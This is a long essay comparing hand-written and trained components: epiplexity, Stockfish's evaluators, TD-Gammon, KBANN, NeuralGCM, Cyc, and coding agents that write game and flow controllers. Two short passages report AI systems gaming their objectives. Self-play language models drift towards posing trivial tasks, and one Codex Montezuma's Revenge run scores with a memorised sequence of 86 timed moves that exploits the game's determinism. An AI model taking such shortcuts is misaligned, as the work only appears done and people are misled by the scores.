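Self-play uses no human data that could supply the information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system on which Leela's developers modelled their engine, has a network with tens of millions of parameters. At 32 bits each, 20 million parameters would take up 640 million bits. The rules fit in a few hundred bytes. Even if we generously allow 100,000 bits for the rules, the training code and the seed together, the bound on K(w) is 6,400 times smaller than the weights written out in full.

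Taken literally, the compact reading is therefore false of AlphaZero. A program that repeats the training run and then plays with the resulting network is thousands of times shorter than the trained state, and it plays exactly the same moves if the original run was deterministic. If it was not, a repeat would give different weights but presumably about the same strength. Minimax is shorter still and would play perfectly, although its exhaustive search could never finish.

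Yet AlphaZero seems to have learned a substantial amount. Its training used thousands of hours on specialised processors and arrived at openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces in different positions. Finzi and colleagues call this conflict one of the apparent paradoxes of information theory. For any deterministic process f, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, so running the process can increase the description length K by at most the length of the process's own description, plus a constant. A deterministic process can't increase Shannon entropy, the standard measure of the average uncertainty in a source, at all.

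The difficulty arises because K ignores running time. Lillicrap and Kording claim that nobody has a compact expression for the *instantaneous* value of a Go position, and the claim depends on the word "instantaneous". They attribute the difficulty partly to the enormous number of possible games, but that number makes minimax slow without adding to the length of the rules or of minimax itself.

Ignoring time also complicates the popular idea that learning is compression. Sakabe and colleagues trained 200 networks of each of five sizes. They estimated each network's complexity by cutting its weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, assigning each distinct block an estimated description length, and adding a small amount for repeats. This estimate followed the training loss more closely than entropy did, which they take as support for the view that training turns random weights into structured ones.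 But by the definition of K, the random starting weights were already simple, since a few lines of code and a short seed can produce them. A method that examines sixteen weights at a time rates them as complex because it can't detect this, and they would look just as complex to a person who did not have the seed.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues propose to measure information relative to an observer whose computing time has a limit. Let X be a random string of n bits, such as a dataset from some source, and let T be the maximum number of steps. They admit as models only those programs P that, within T steps, can calculate the probability P(x) of any given string x and can also generate samples. An efficient code gives likely strings short codewords, so sending x with the help of P takes about log₂ 1/P(x) bits. Sending the model itself takes |P| bits.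 Now let P* be the admissible program that minimises the expected total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E stands for the average over X. The *epiplexity* of X, short for epistemic complexity, is the length of this best model, S_T(X) = |P*|. The *time-bounded entropy* is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that an observer with that model still can't predict.

For example, let X be 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that a program treating the coin as fair takes 10 bits and needs another 1,000 for the tosses, a total of 1,010. A program that includes the bias might take 50 bits but need only about 469 for the tosses, a total of 519. If these are the only two candidates, the epiplexity is 50 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 469. With only ten tosses, the fair-coin program has the smaller total, 20 bits compared with about 55. On a larger dataset,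 a more detailed model can save more bits than it adds, so epiplexity typically grows with the amount of data.

The effect of the time limit is clearest with a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. If one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's K is at most 256 plus the length of the generator and a constant. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for feasible computation. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits while its epiplexity stays close to a constant, so the deterministic generator has created randomness for this observer but no structure.

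### Estimating structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search all programs that run within a realistic time limit, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simpler method uses the loss curve, which records how badly a network predicts each new example before training on it. When losses are measured in bits, the estimated length of the model is the area between the curve and the final loss. If the losses on five successive examples are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the final network would have a loss of 3 bits on each, the estimate is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple data, because the loss falls quickly and then levels off. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over many examples.

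This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be an upper bound on anything. In a slower method, a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates. The number of bits needed at each step depends on how much the two networks' predictions differ, and the total is the length of an actual code for the student. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, though the first tends to give figures several times higher. With either method, the researchers vary network size and training length to find the smallest total description for each amount of computation.

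They applied the slower method to elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so eight bits specify a rule. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15 they soon predicted almost perfectly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30 they made no progress, and the data had high entropy but almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly with more computation, and the epiplexity was high. The programs behind the three datasets differ by only one byte, so the extra structure can't have been in the text of the rule.

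In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out a row after every four steps. At smaller compute budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning how patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the short rule and now had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. If so, the direct networks' elaborate knowledge of patterns was a substitute for computing time.

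Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in a similar way. An observer with unlimited time needs only minimax and the rules. An observer with less time, but enough to repeat the self-play training, also needs only a short program, because the definition counts the training code as part of the model. The weights can count as a large amount of structure only for an observer who doesn't have time for the training run. This seems a reasonable description of someone who wants to play chess without first repeating the training, but it means that the amount AlphaZero learned is undefined until one chooses a time limit.

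The estimates suggest that structure is a small part of the information in ordinary data. Finzi and colleagues found that, at a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, more than 99 per cent of the information in CIFAR-5M, a collection of small images, was random, mostly the exact values of pixels. Of the three kinds of data they compared, text from the web had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games.

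They also derive a formula for much larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. With unlimited computing power, the part of the loss that depends on training data is (D₀/D)^β after D tokens, or word fragments, where D₀ and β are constants that depend on the kind of data. The area above the final loss is then

S = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β).

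For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion, so a trillion tokens give about 9 × 10^10 bits, or 11 gigabytes, of structure and about 330 gigabytes of entropy. The same formula gives about 0.6 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of 32 × 32 images. These figures rely on the less rigorous method and extend the scaling laws to an unreachable limit, so the contrast between text and images is more informative than either number.

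Some evidence suggests that the measure picks out something useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Recovering the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, both networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side had the advantage. Finzi and colleagues caution that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, since the extra structure may be irrelevant to it.

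Not every self-play loop keeps producing structure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that set themselves tasks, attempt them and check their own answers. All three activities use the same pretrained weights, so they create no new Shannon information, but they can change how much a learner with limited computing power can extract. These loops often stall. In one system the paper cites, the model drifted towards setting trivial problems, such as a function that returns its own input. In others, performance peaked early and then declined. A useful task must contain structure the model has not yet learned, but not be so hard that it looks like noise to the model. Chess has an advantage here because a stronger opponent makes the next games harder.

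### Work stored in the weights

The physicist Charles Bennett had proposed another way to take time into account in 1988. The *logical depth* of a string is, roughly, the time that a nearly shortest program needs to print it. In a simple version, the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most b bits longer than the shortest one, for a chosen b. A record of coin tosses is shallow because a program that contains it can print it at once, and 010101… is shallow because a simple loop can print it. Bennett's example of a deep object was a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from calculating the results.

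AlphaZero's weights are probably deep in this sense, since the only known short program for them takes a very long time to run. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. If the weights are deep, no shortcut from the rules would have produced them quickly. But nobody has shown that they are deep, and a program only slightly longer than the shortest might generate them in minutes.

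Depth is a number of steps and does not depend on how much computing time an observer has. Epiplexity is a number of bits for a given time limit. Epiplexity is more useful for the compact reading because it suggests a version that the example of AlphaZero does not refute: no procedure is both much shorter than the trained state and comparably fast. This version also avoids Chaitin's obstacle, because with a fixed time limit one could in principle try every program up to a given length and stop each when its time ran out. In practice the search is infeasible, since there are about 2^1,000,000 candidate programs of a million bits.

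All the large measurements of epiplexity come from trained networks, and a shorter program that is just as fast may exist. Researchers can prove only much smaller amounts. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, whereas their formula gives an estimate of about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens of text.

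Neither measure depends on who is trying to write the program, so neither can settle the practical reading. Settling it requires evidence from people and coding agents who try to write such components or to recover short programs from trained weights.

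## Hand-written and trained versions of the same component

One way to test the practical reading is to replace a hand-written component of a system with one trained for the same job, leave the rest unchanged and compare the results. Engineers rarely do this cleanly, because they want a better system and improve other parts at the same time. Chess programmers have come closest, since two versions of an engine can play each other tens of thousands of times.

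### Two evaluators under one search

Stockfish's developers started the project in 2008 and spent the next twelve years adding and adjusting terms in its evaluator, such as king safety. According to Stockfish's release history, from version 3 onwards they had a dedicated framework for test games between versions. Version 11 was the last to rely on the handcrafted evaluator alone. The developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, could hold its own against the human world champion even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. So people had already written an evaluator good enough for superhuman play.

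The trained evaluator, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network", came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. In the August 2020 version, the first layer has an input for each combination of a king's square, the type and colour of another piece, and that piece's square. This makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs with 256 weights each, or about 10.5 million weights. At most 30 of the inputs are on at once, and the layer adds up their weights. When a piece other than a king moves, one input goes off and another comes on, so the program subtracts 256 numbers and adds 256 others instead of recomputing the whole sum. Without this shortcut, the network might have slowed the search too much to be worth using.

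The developers played the two evaluators against each other under the same search, with the same time on the clock. In the first test, each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. According to Stockfish's test log, the trained evaluator won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. If a draw counts as half a win, its share of the points was s = 0.6304. Chess players express such differences in Elo points, and the formula is

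Elo difference = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s)),

which gives 92.8, with a margin of error of about 2. A second test, of 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, gave 89.5. For comparison, all the changes in version 11 together had gained about 50.

This is good evidence that the trained evaluator was better, but its training targets came from a hand-written search, which probably used the handcrafted evaluator at first. A network that learns to predict the result of a search from the position alone has learned some of what the search computes, which would explain how it could beat the evaluator used to train it. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200810-0529* (2020) records a small change in the method a few days after the announcement. The new network was trained on the value the search returned, instead of the evaluator's value for the position at the end of the search's preferred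 line.

The handcrafted evaluator was still faster. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a patch from the same month that used the network only when material was fairly even and the handcrafted evaluator otherwise. The patch made the engine up to 10 per cent faster and gained about 20 Elo, presumably because a rough evaluation is good enough when one side is a rook ahead.

That advantage had nearly disappeared by July 2023, when the developers removed the old formula. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the engine by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their reasons. The formula took up about a quarter of the engine's code and no longer mattered much, although they thought it was probably the best of its kind. They had kept it partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network, but it had not. In version 16.1, a second,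 smaller network took over the easily decided positions. The developers removed it in version 19 because it had underperformed in some positions.

Stockfish's contributors later brought chess concepts back as inputs to the network. In version 18 they added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and in version 19 they added inputs for pairs of pawns. People again chose what to look for and wrote the code that detects it, but training sets how much each threat is worth.

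Later estimates of the gap between the two evaluators are much larger. The project's wiki, copied in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluator about 250 Elo behind, and a comparison on a chess programmers' forum found a gap of nearly 300. Oster (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, objected that the developers had since adapted the search to the network, and that these changes might not help the old evaluator at all. The old evaluator had also not changed since version 12. The August 2020 tests measure the effect of the swap better because the later figures include years of work that benefited only the network.

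The size of the gain also seems to depend on how much work went into the written version. In *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, Eetu Rantala announced that his small engine Ratsu had gained 331 Elo against its previous version when a network replaced its handcrafted evaluator. That corresponds to 87 per cent of the points, compared with 63 per cent for Stockfish. The Ratsu figure comes from its author alone and covers a whole release, but the difference is what one would expect if a dozen years of hand-tuning had already given Stockfish much of what a network can provide.

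Stockfish remains the strongest engine in the main competitions. In April 2026 it beat Reckless, another engine with a trained evaluator, by 59 points to 41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 29th season. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that this was its twelfth title in a row. In Stockfish's own tests, version 19 is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18.

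### Backgammon with and without expert features

Gerald Tesauro of IBM had compared written and learned knowledge in backgammon about thirty years earlier. His program Neurogammon won the backgammon tournament at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989. Its network learned from examples of expert moves, and its inputs included features Tesauro had written to describe things experts care about, such as how well a row of points blocks the opponent.

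In the first version of its successor, TD-Gammon, Tesauro removed both kinds of help. The network had 198 inputs that recorded little more than how many checkers of each colour stood on each point. It learned from self-play using *temporal difference learning*. The network estimates the chance of winning before and after each move. The update rule shifts the earlier estimate towards the later one and, at the end of the game, the last estimate towards the actual result. The initial weights were random, so the first games were aimless and could last for hundreds or thousands of moves. After 300,000 games, the program was about as strong as Neurogammon.

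Tesauro then put Neurogammon's features back, and the program became much stronger.

| Version | Expert features | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | no | 300,000 | about level with Neurogammon |
| 1.0 | yes | 300,000 | lost 13 points in 51 games against leading players |
| 2.0 | yes | 800,000 | lost 7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | yes | 1,500,000 | lost 1 point in 40 games |

The comparison is less clean than the one in chess, because version 1.0 also had twice as many hidden units as version 0.0, and from version 2.0 a hand-written search looked further ahead. A few dozen games are also weak evidence of skill when the game uses dice. Hans Berliner's hand-written program BKG 9.8 beat the reigning world champion 7–1 in 1979, but Berliner's own analysis later showed that the champion had played better and the program had been lucky. Still, self-play alone matched the expert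 features and examples combined, and adding the features to self-play helped further.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. With an opening roll of 2 and 1, experts used to move one checker to an exposed spot on their own side, hoping to secure an important point there on the next turn. TD-Gammon gave a higher value to separating the two checkers furthest from home. Players tested the alternatives by having a program play out each position thousands of times, and most came to prefer the network's move. No book contained this advice before the network found it, but it then fitted easily into a table of opening moves. The network's evaluations of mid-game positions have been much harder to put into a table.

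### Rules as the starting point for training

In TD-Gammon, the hand-written knowledge was in the inputs. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, a system that puts such knowledge into the weights.

KBANN turns each rule into a unit. Suppose A holds if B, C and D are true and E is false. The unit for A gets a weight of 4 from each of B, C and D, a weight of −4 from E, and a threshold of (3 − ½) × 4 = 10. If all the conditions hold, the sum is 12, which is 2 above the threshold, and the unit's output is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 0.88. If one condition fails, the sum is 8 and the output is about 0.12. For a rule with alternatives, the threshold is 2, so any one of them is enough. The OR unit works this way, with smaller numbers. The program then adds connections with weights near zero from inputs that don't appear in the rules, and trains the network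 in the usual way.

One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that come before genes in bacteria. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, and a set of rules that a colleague, Michiel Noordewier, had taken from the biological literature. The rules were so strict that none of the 53 promoters satisfied them, so they did only as well as a program that always answers "no".

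They were very useful as a starting point for training. In 1990 the three researchers tested several methods on these sequences, leaving out one sequence at a time and training on the rest. KBANN made 4 errors in 106, and a network that started from random weights made 8. A set of filters that the biologist Michael O'Neill had refined by hand, without training, made 12. These differences are only a few sequences, but the advantage was larger with small training sets, where Towell and Shavlik found that KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final result, while the ordinary network needed more than 50.

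They also looked for the source of KBANN's advantage. Networks with the layout of the rules but random weights did no better than ordinary ones. Networks connected mainly to the letters that the rules mention did better than ordinary ones but worse than KBANN. So the rules helped partly by identifying the relevant letters and partly by supplying useful combinations of them. KBANN still did better than ordinary training when one irrelevant condition was added to the rules for every two real ones, but it did worse when 30 per cent of the conditions were reversed.

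A second task was to find the boundaries at which cells cut pieces out of a copied gene. The rules classified 61 per cent of the examples correctly, again mostly by labelling them "neither". KBANN was much more accurate than the ordinary network when both had few training examples, but about two percentage points less accurate with the largest training set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a different and better solution. Their results fit the later history of chess evaluators fairly well, in that written knowledge reduces the number of examples needed but may hinder a system when examples are plentiful.

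### Learned clouds in written air

Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. A hand-written program, the solver, uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between the boxes. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a box, so modellers add formulas, called *parameterisations*, that estimate their combined effect. Modellers base these formulas partly on physics and partly on judgement, and spend years adjusting their constants.

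In 2024, Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published NeuralGCM, which keeps a hand-written solver but replaces the parameterisations with a neural network that works on one vertical column of air at a time. They wrote the solver so that a computer could calculate how a small change in any weight would alter the forecast. This let them train the network inside the running model by comparing its forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather that followed. During training, they lengthened the forecasts from six hours to five days.

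NeuralGCM forecast the weather up to 15 days ahead about as well as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose model was the usual standard, and used far less computing. But ECMWF's model also has a different solver and a much finer grid, so the comparison is between two whole systems. It shows that a trained component can do the job of the written formulas, but not how much better or worse the component does it.

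The written formulas may still have an advantage in unfamiliar conditions. When Kochkov and colleagues warmed the oceans in their model by one or two degrees, the simulated climate responded broadly as expected, but with four degrees it drifted. They concluded that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. In Valiant's framework, such climates come from a different distribution than the training examples. There is some reason to expect formulas that encode physics to hold there too, although modellers also tuned them to the present climate. Stability was another weakness of Kochkov's model, as only 22 of 37 simulations that started in 1980 completed forty years.

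Forecasting centres have since adopted trained systems that, unlike NeuralGCM, have no written solver. ECMWF put its trained model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. It reported gains of up to 20 per cent over its physics-based model on some measures. The American weather service followed in December 2025 with a trained global model and an ensemble that combines trained and physics-based forecasts. It said that the first version of the trained model was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. Both centres were still running their written models at the start of 2026. The trained models also depend on written physics, because they start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based forecast. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's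 arrival that drew on NeuralGCM and AIFS.

### Thirty million assertions

There has been no comparable swap for everyday knowledge, but Cyc shows how much of it people managed to write by hand. Douglas Lenat began the project in Texas in 1984. His staff wrote assertions in a formal language, and a program drew conclusions from them. In one of Lenat's examples, a search for a picture of a happy person should find a photograph captioned "a man watching his daughter learn to walk". To make this match, Cyc needs assertions that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when those they love achieve something.

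In 1986, Lenat estimated that Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million assertions. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 history of the project, puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. Those person-years are two-thirds of the labour of Turing's sixty programmers over fifty years.

Cyc had some commercial uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find patients who met complicated criteria. But Lenat had expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn most of the rest by reading, and this never happened on the scale he hoped for. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) otherwise argues for keeping knowledge in explicit form, but it cites Cyc as a hand-built resource that took large investments and remained incomplete.

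Lenat defended Cyc by arguing that learning happens only at the edge of what is already known, so somebody has to write the first few million facts whatever method comes later. In 2023, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc, unlike language models, could show each step it took to reach an answer, and a person could check the steps or correct a single assertion. They proposed using Cyc to give language models reliable knowledge and to check their output. Their argument about inspection is a good one, but it concerns trust, not how much everyday knowledge Cyc covered. Outsiders have had trouble judging its coverage because most of Cyc was never public.

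Cyc's staff could write down almost any particular fact once somebody had thought of it, but they could not think of all the facts or foresee how they would interact. Towell and Shavlik had listed similar problems with large rule sets in general, which are hard to complete, slow to use, and hard to modify because one change has effects elsewhere. Lenat's team had to write more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs to make Cyc fast enough. Language models now answer many of the everyday questions that Cyc was meant to answer, but they had trillions of words of text to learn from, so this is hardly an equal comparison between writing and training.

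### Endgames, where written code is better

When few pieces are left on a chessboard, a written procedure can produce exact results, which a trained component could at most equal. The procedure starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. When no more positions can be marked as won or lost, the rest are draws. The results are stored in tablebases, which now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Stockfish has been able to consult tablebases since version 6.

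Trained components do make mistakes in these positions. Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared Leela Chess Zero with the tables in 2021 and found that its networks, choosing moves without a search, sometimes gave away a win or a draw even with very few pieces on the board. Searching before each move removed many of the errors. The tables are more accurate but need far more storage. Those for seven pieces take up about 17 terabytes, while a network of well under a gigabyte gives a useful estimate for any position. Each further piece makes the tables many times larger, so nobody will build them for the full board.

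### Effort on each side

Stockfish is the best evidence here for the practical reading. Skilled developers worked on its hand-written evaluator for twelve years with an exact test of success, but a network that contributors combined with the same search within months still beat it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, the result applies only to these developers and their method. They changed a few terms at a time and kept the changes that won games. This is a slow way to search for a good evaluator, and it would probably have missed one that required changing thousands of terms together.

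The published cases are also selective, because developers announce a swap when the trained component performs better and seldom write about a network they tried and abandoned. A full count of attempts might be less favourable to training, particularly for jobs such as generating legal chess moves, where the hand-written code is already exact and fast and there is little reason to try a network.

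None of these results can show that a better hand-written version was impossible. The loss of 90 Elo shows only that one hand-written evaluator was weaker, and even Cyc's 2,000 person-years of work tested only one organisation's approach in one formal language. To learn more, somebody would have to keep improving the hand-written version with the same test games and computing time as the trained one. In chess that work stopped in 2020, when the developers froze the old evaluator, so nobody knows how much of the gap further work could have closed.

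## Programs and weights written by AI models

Coding agents can do the kind of work that Stockfish's developers gave up in 2020. Jiayi Weng, who maintains EnvPool, a library for running game environments, thinks that programs made of hand-written rules often looked hopeless only because they took too much work to maintain. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, he describes how such programs usually decline. Someone adds a rule to fix one case, a second case breaks, they add an exception, and soon nobody dares to delete anything. A coding agent can review the failures, revise the rules and rerun the tests far more often than most teams of people could.

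### A loop of failures and edits

Weng wanted to check automatically that EnvPool's games behaved correctly, but running a neural network for every check took too much compute. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a strategy for Breakout, and got a mediocre program. He then asked it to try out the controls, write code to locate the ball and the paddle, play full games, log the scores, record videos, look for the cause of each failure and edit the program. It also had to simplify the code and check that its changes hadn't broken anything.

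In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, then a second wall. Codex's first working program predicted where the ball would come down and moved the paddle there, which scored 99. A later version scored 387 and then stopped gaining points. The paddle never missed the ball, but the ball was stuck in a loop that touched no bricks. Codex found this in the video and added a rule that, after 1,024 steps without a point, makes the paddle aim 12 pixels to one side of the landing point, later 12 pixels to the other side, and then 6 pixels each way. This knocked the ball out of its loop, and the score rose to 507.

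The program had also been moving the paddle too far ahead of fast, low balls, and correcting this brought the score to 839. Many further ideas did not help. Codex then phased out the deliberate mis-aiming as the ball neared the paddle and allowed for a slight lag in the paddle's movement. This version scored 864, the maximum, in all three games. It read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. Codex replaced that step with code that finds them by colour on the screen, and the program reached 864 again after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns that this figure does not measure learning from images alone, because the strategy was already finished.

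A reader can trace the reason for the sideways aim to one loop in one video, which nobody can do for a weight in a large network. But Codex found the program's rules and constants by trial and error against a score, so the program is a product of optimisation as well as a procedure that people can read.

Weng's other main example is Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run. Codex first wrote a rhythmic gait in which each joint follows a repeating wave, and after some adjustments this scored 3,162. It then added planning, so that at every step the program tests dozens of small corrections to the gait in its own copy of the physics simulator, makes the first move of the best one, and plans again. The average over five runs rose to about 6,000, which Weng says is in the range of common results for trained networks. However, nearly half of that score depends on access to a simulator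 during the run, which a typical trained controller doesn't have.

### Fifty-seven Atari games

To check whether he had picked easy examples, Weng ran the same process on the 57 Atari games that researchers commonly use as a test. For each game, Codex worked three times from the screen and three times from the game's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody gave it hints during the runs.

Scores for these games usually set random play at 0 and a human tester at 1. Codex's programs had a median score of 0.83 when using the better kind of input for each game. Two standard implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common method for training a network from rewards) had medians of 0.80 and 0.98. Codex's programs were relatively strong in Tennis, Skiing and Bowling, and much weaker than the trained networks in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. The programs improved faster than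 the networks at first, though Weng counts only steps of play, not the computing Codex used to read logs and write code.

The weakest success came in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross rooms full of traps to collect a key. One run scored 400 points with a list of 86 timed moves that barely depends on what is on the screen. Such a list works only if the game unfolds the same way each time, and Weng's settings left out the random repetition of moves that researchers often add to prevent this. The list hardly counts as knowledge under the working definition, which requires correct behaviour on new cases. Weng calls it a boundary case and thinks that such games need programs that can plan, remember and recover from mistakes.

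### Controllers for moving fluids

Paul Garnier, Jonathan Viquerat and Elie Hachem made a stricter comparison in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. Their 13 simulated tasks include reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets and calming a heated fluid with heaters underneath it. The agents had the same budget of simulation steps as the training methods, and steps spent on abandoned attempts counted toward it. They could not use neural networks or copy the simulator to look ahead, as the Ant program does.

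The best written controller beat the best of three training methods in eight tasks, matched it in two and fell short in three. One of the strongest results was in a channel with turbulent flow, where the written controller reduced drag by nearly 40 per cent and the best trained one by about 30 per cent. The controller measures two velocities at each point on the wall, one along the flow (u) and one away from the wall (v), and rescales each relative to the rest of that wall. It then computes

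s = 0.211·u − 0.264·v,

averages s with its neighbours, subtracts the mean for that wall and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3. When the researchers removed the rescaling, the score collapsed.

Some of the other controllers are even simpler. The one for mixing a fluid does not use its sensor readings. It applies one action for 42 steps, another for the next 42, and then the first again until the episode ends at step 100. A fixed schedule like this hardly shows skill, and if it does well, the task does not require much knowledge.

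Some of the written controllers contain trained numbers. The controller for the cylinder with jets starts from a weighted sum of sensor readings plus an offset, as the OR unit does, and the paper describes its weights as a "learned vector". This was one of the three tasks in which a trained controller did better than the written one. Garnier and colleagues also tested the controllers for 400 steps instead of the original 80. The PPO controller became unstable soon after passing the length of its training episodes, while the written controller and one from another training method stayed stable.

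Results depended heavily on which agent wrote the solution. On seven of the tasks, Codex, which cost about $12 per task, had an average normalised score of 1.13. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.50, and two of Anthropic's models fell in between. So when Gemini is the only agent available, it may be true that no available author could have written a solution to a task, even though Codex could have.

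### Recognising images

Weng does not expect this approach to work for everything, and says that with what he knows today, he cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. Codex wrote code that finds enemies and supplies in the shooting game VizDoom by looking for patches of certain colours and brightness, but a game draws its objects in much the same way every time. No colour threshold will pick out the dogs in a collection of photographs. The flow experiments also give some evidence that written rules handle rich input poorly. When Garnier and colleagues offered the agent measurements from the whole flow around the cylinder instead of a few sensors, it found worse controllers.

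In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, to write the weights of a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Astra had no tools and no images, and had to give all the weights in one reply. It designed detectors for strokes, loops and inked regions, and a second layer that matched them against several imagined forms of each digit. Over three attempts, its networks classified an average of 50 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 97 per cent for a trained network of the same shape. Astra's networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

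The same researchers also tried a very simple classifier, which compares each image with the average image of each digit. It got 82 per cent right. A programmer could write it in a few lines, but it needs 10 × 784 = 7,840 averages calculated from the training images. Astra probably lacked data more than a clever procedure. We therefore can't tell from this test how well an agent could do if it could look at thousands of digits and revise its rules, as Codex did in Breakout.

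An agent that can use data can also train a network. In the main setting of *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), coding agents write and run their own training code to build programs that mark out structures in medical images. The weights still come from the images, even though an AI model wrote the code.

### The smallest adding machine

Everybody knows the procedure for addition. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard, AdderBoard, for the smallest transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. It began when he asked two coding agents to train the smallest one they could. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people and their agents then made much smaller ones. In April 2026, the smallest trained network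 had 62 parameters and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10, and both passed every test.

The rules require a genuine transformer that writes its answer one digit at a time. The code that runs it must also work for a different task if someone swaps the weights, so nobody can hide the addition in the code. Entries in the trained category must use a training method that would also work on other problems.

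The parameter count understates how much information is needed to describe a network. A number that appears in several places counts once, and the code that tells the network where each digit stands isn't counted unless it is learned. In the ten-parameter network, this code repeats every 19 positions, and the choice of 19 isn't counted. Two of the other hand-set networks also rely on 64-bit arithmetic, so a single parameter may contain a lot of information.

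Passing the tests means slightly different things for hand-set and trained weights. The main test uses 10,000 random pairs of numbers out of 10^20 possible ones. The hardest sums are those in which a carry from the last digit runs through all the others. This happens when the two last digits add up to at least 10, which has a probability of 0.45, and each of the other nine pairs of digits adds up to exactly 9, which has a probability of 0.1. A random test will almost never include such a sum, since the chance is 0.45 × 10^−9 per pair of numbers, and Papailiopoulos adds ten extreme cases. Someone who sets weights by hand can also explain why they work for every sum, while for a trained network somebody first has to find out what it computes.

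Papailiopoulos explains the gap between 10 and 62 by pointing out that a person can write down a solution that training would never find. Here the trained state is larger than the written one although it does nothing more, which is unsurprising for a task people have understood for centuries. The size of a trained state can therefore exaggerate how much knowledge the task needs.

### Weights written in a single reply

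Many AdderBoard contributors spent a long time refining a few numbers. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that Astra could write 20,486 weights in one reply, without tools. The resulting network scored 517 in a miniature version of Breakout. Networks of the same shape that the group trained with PPO scored no more than 25.

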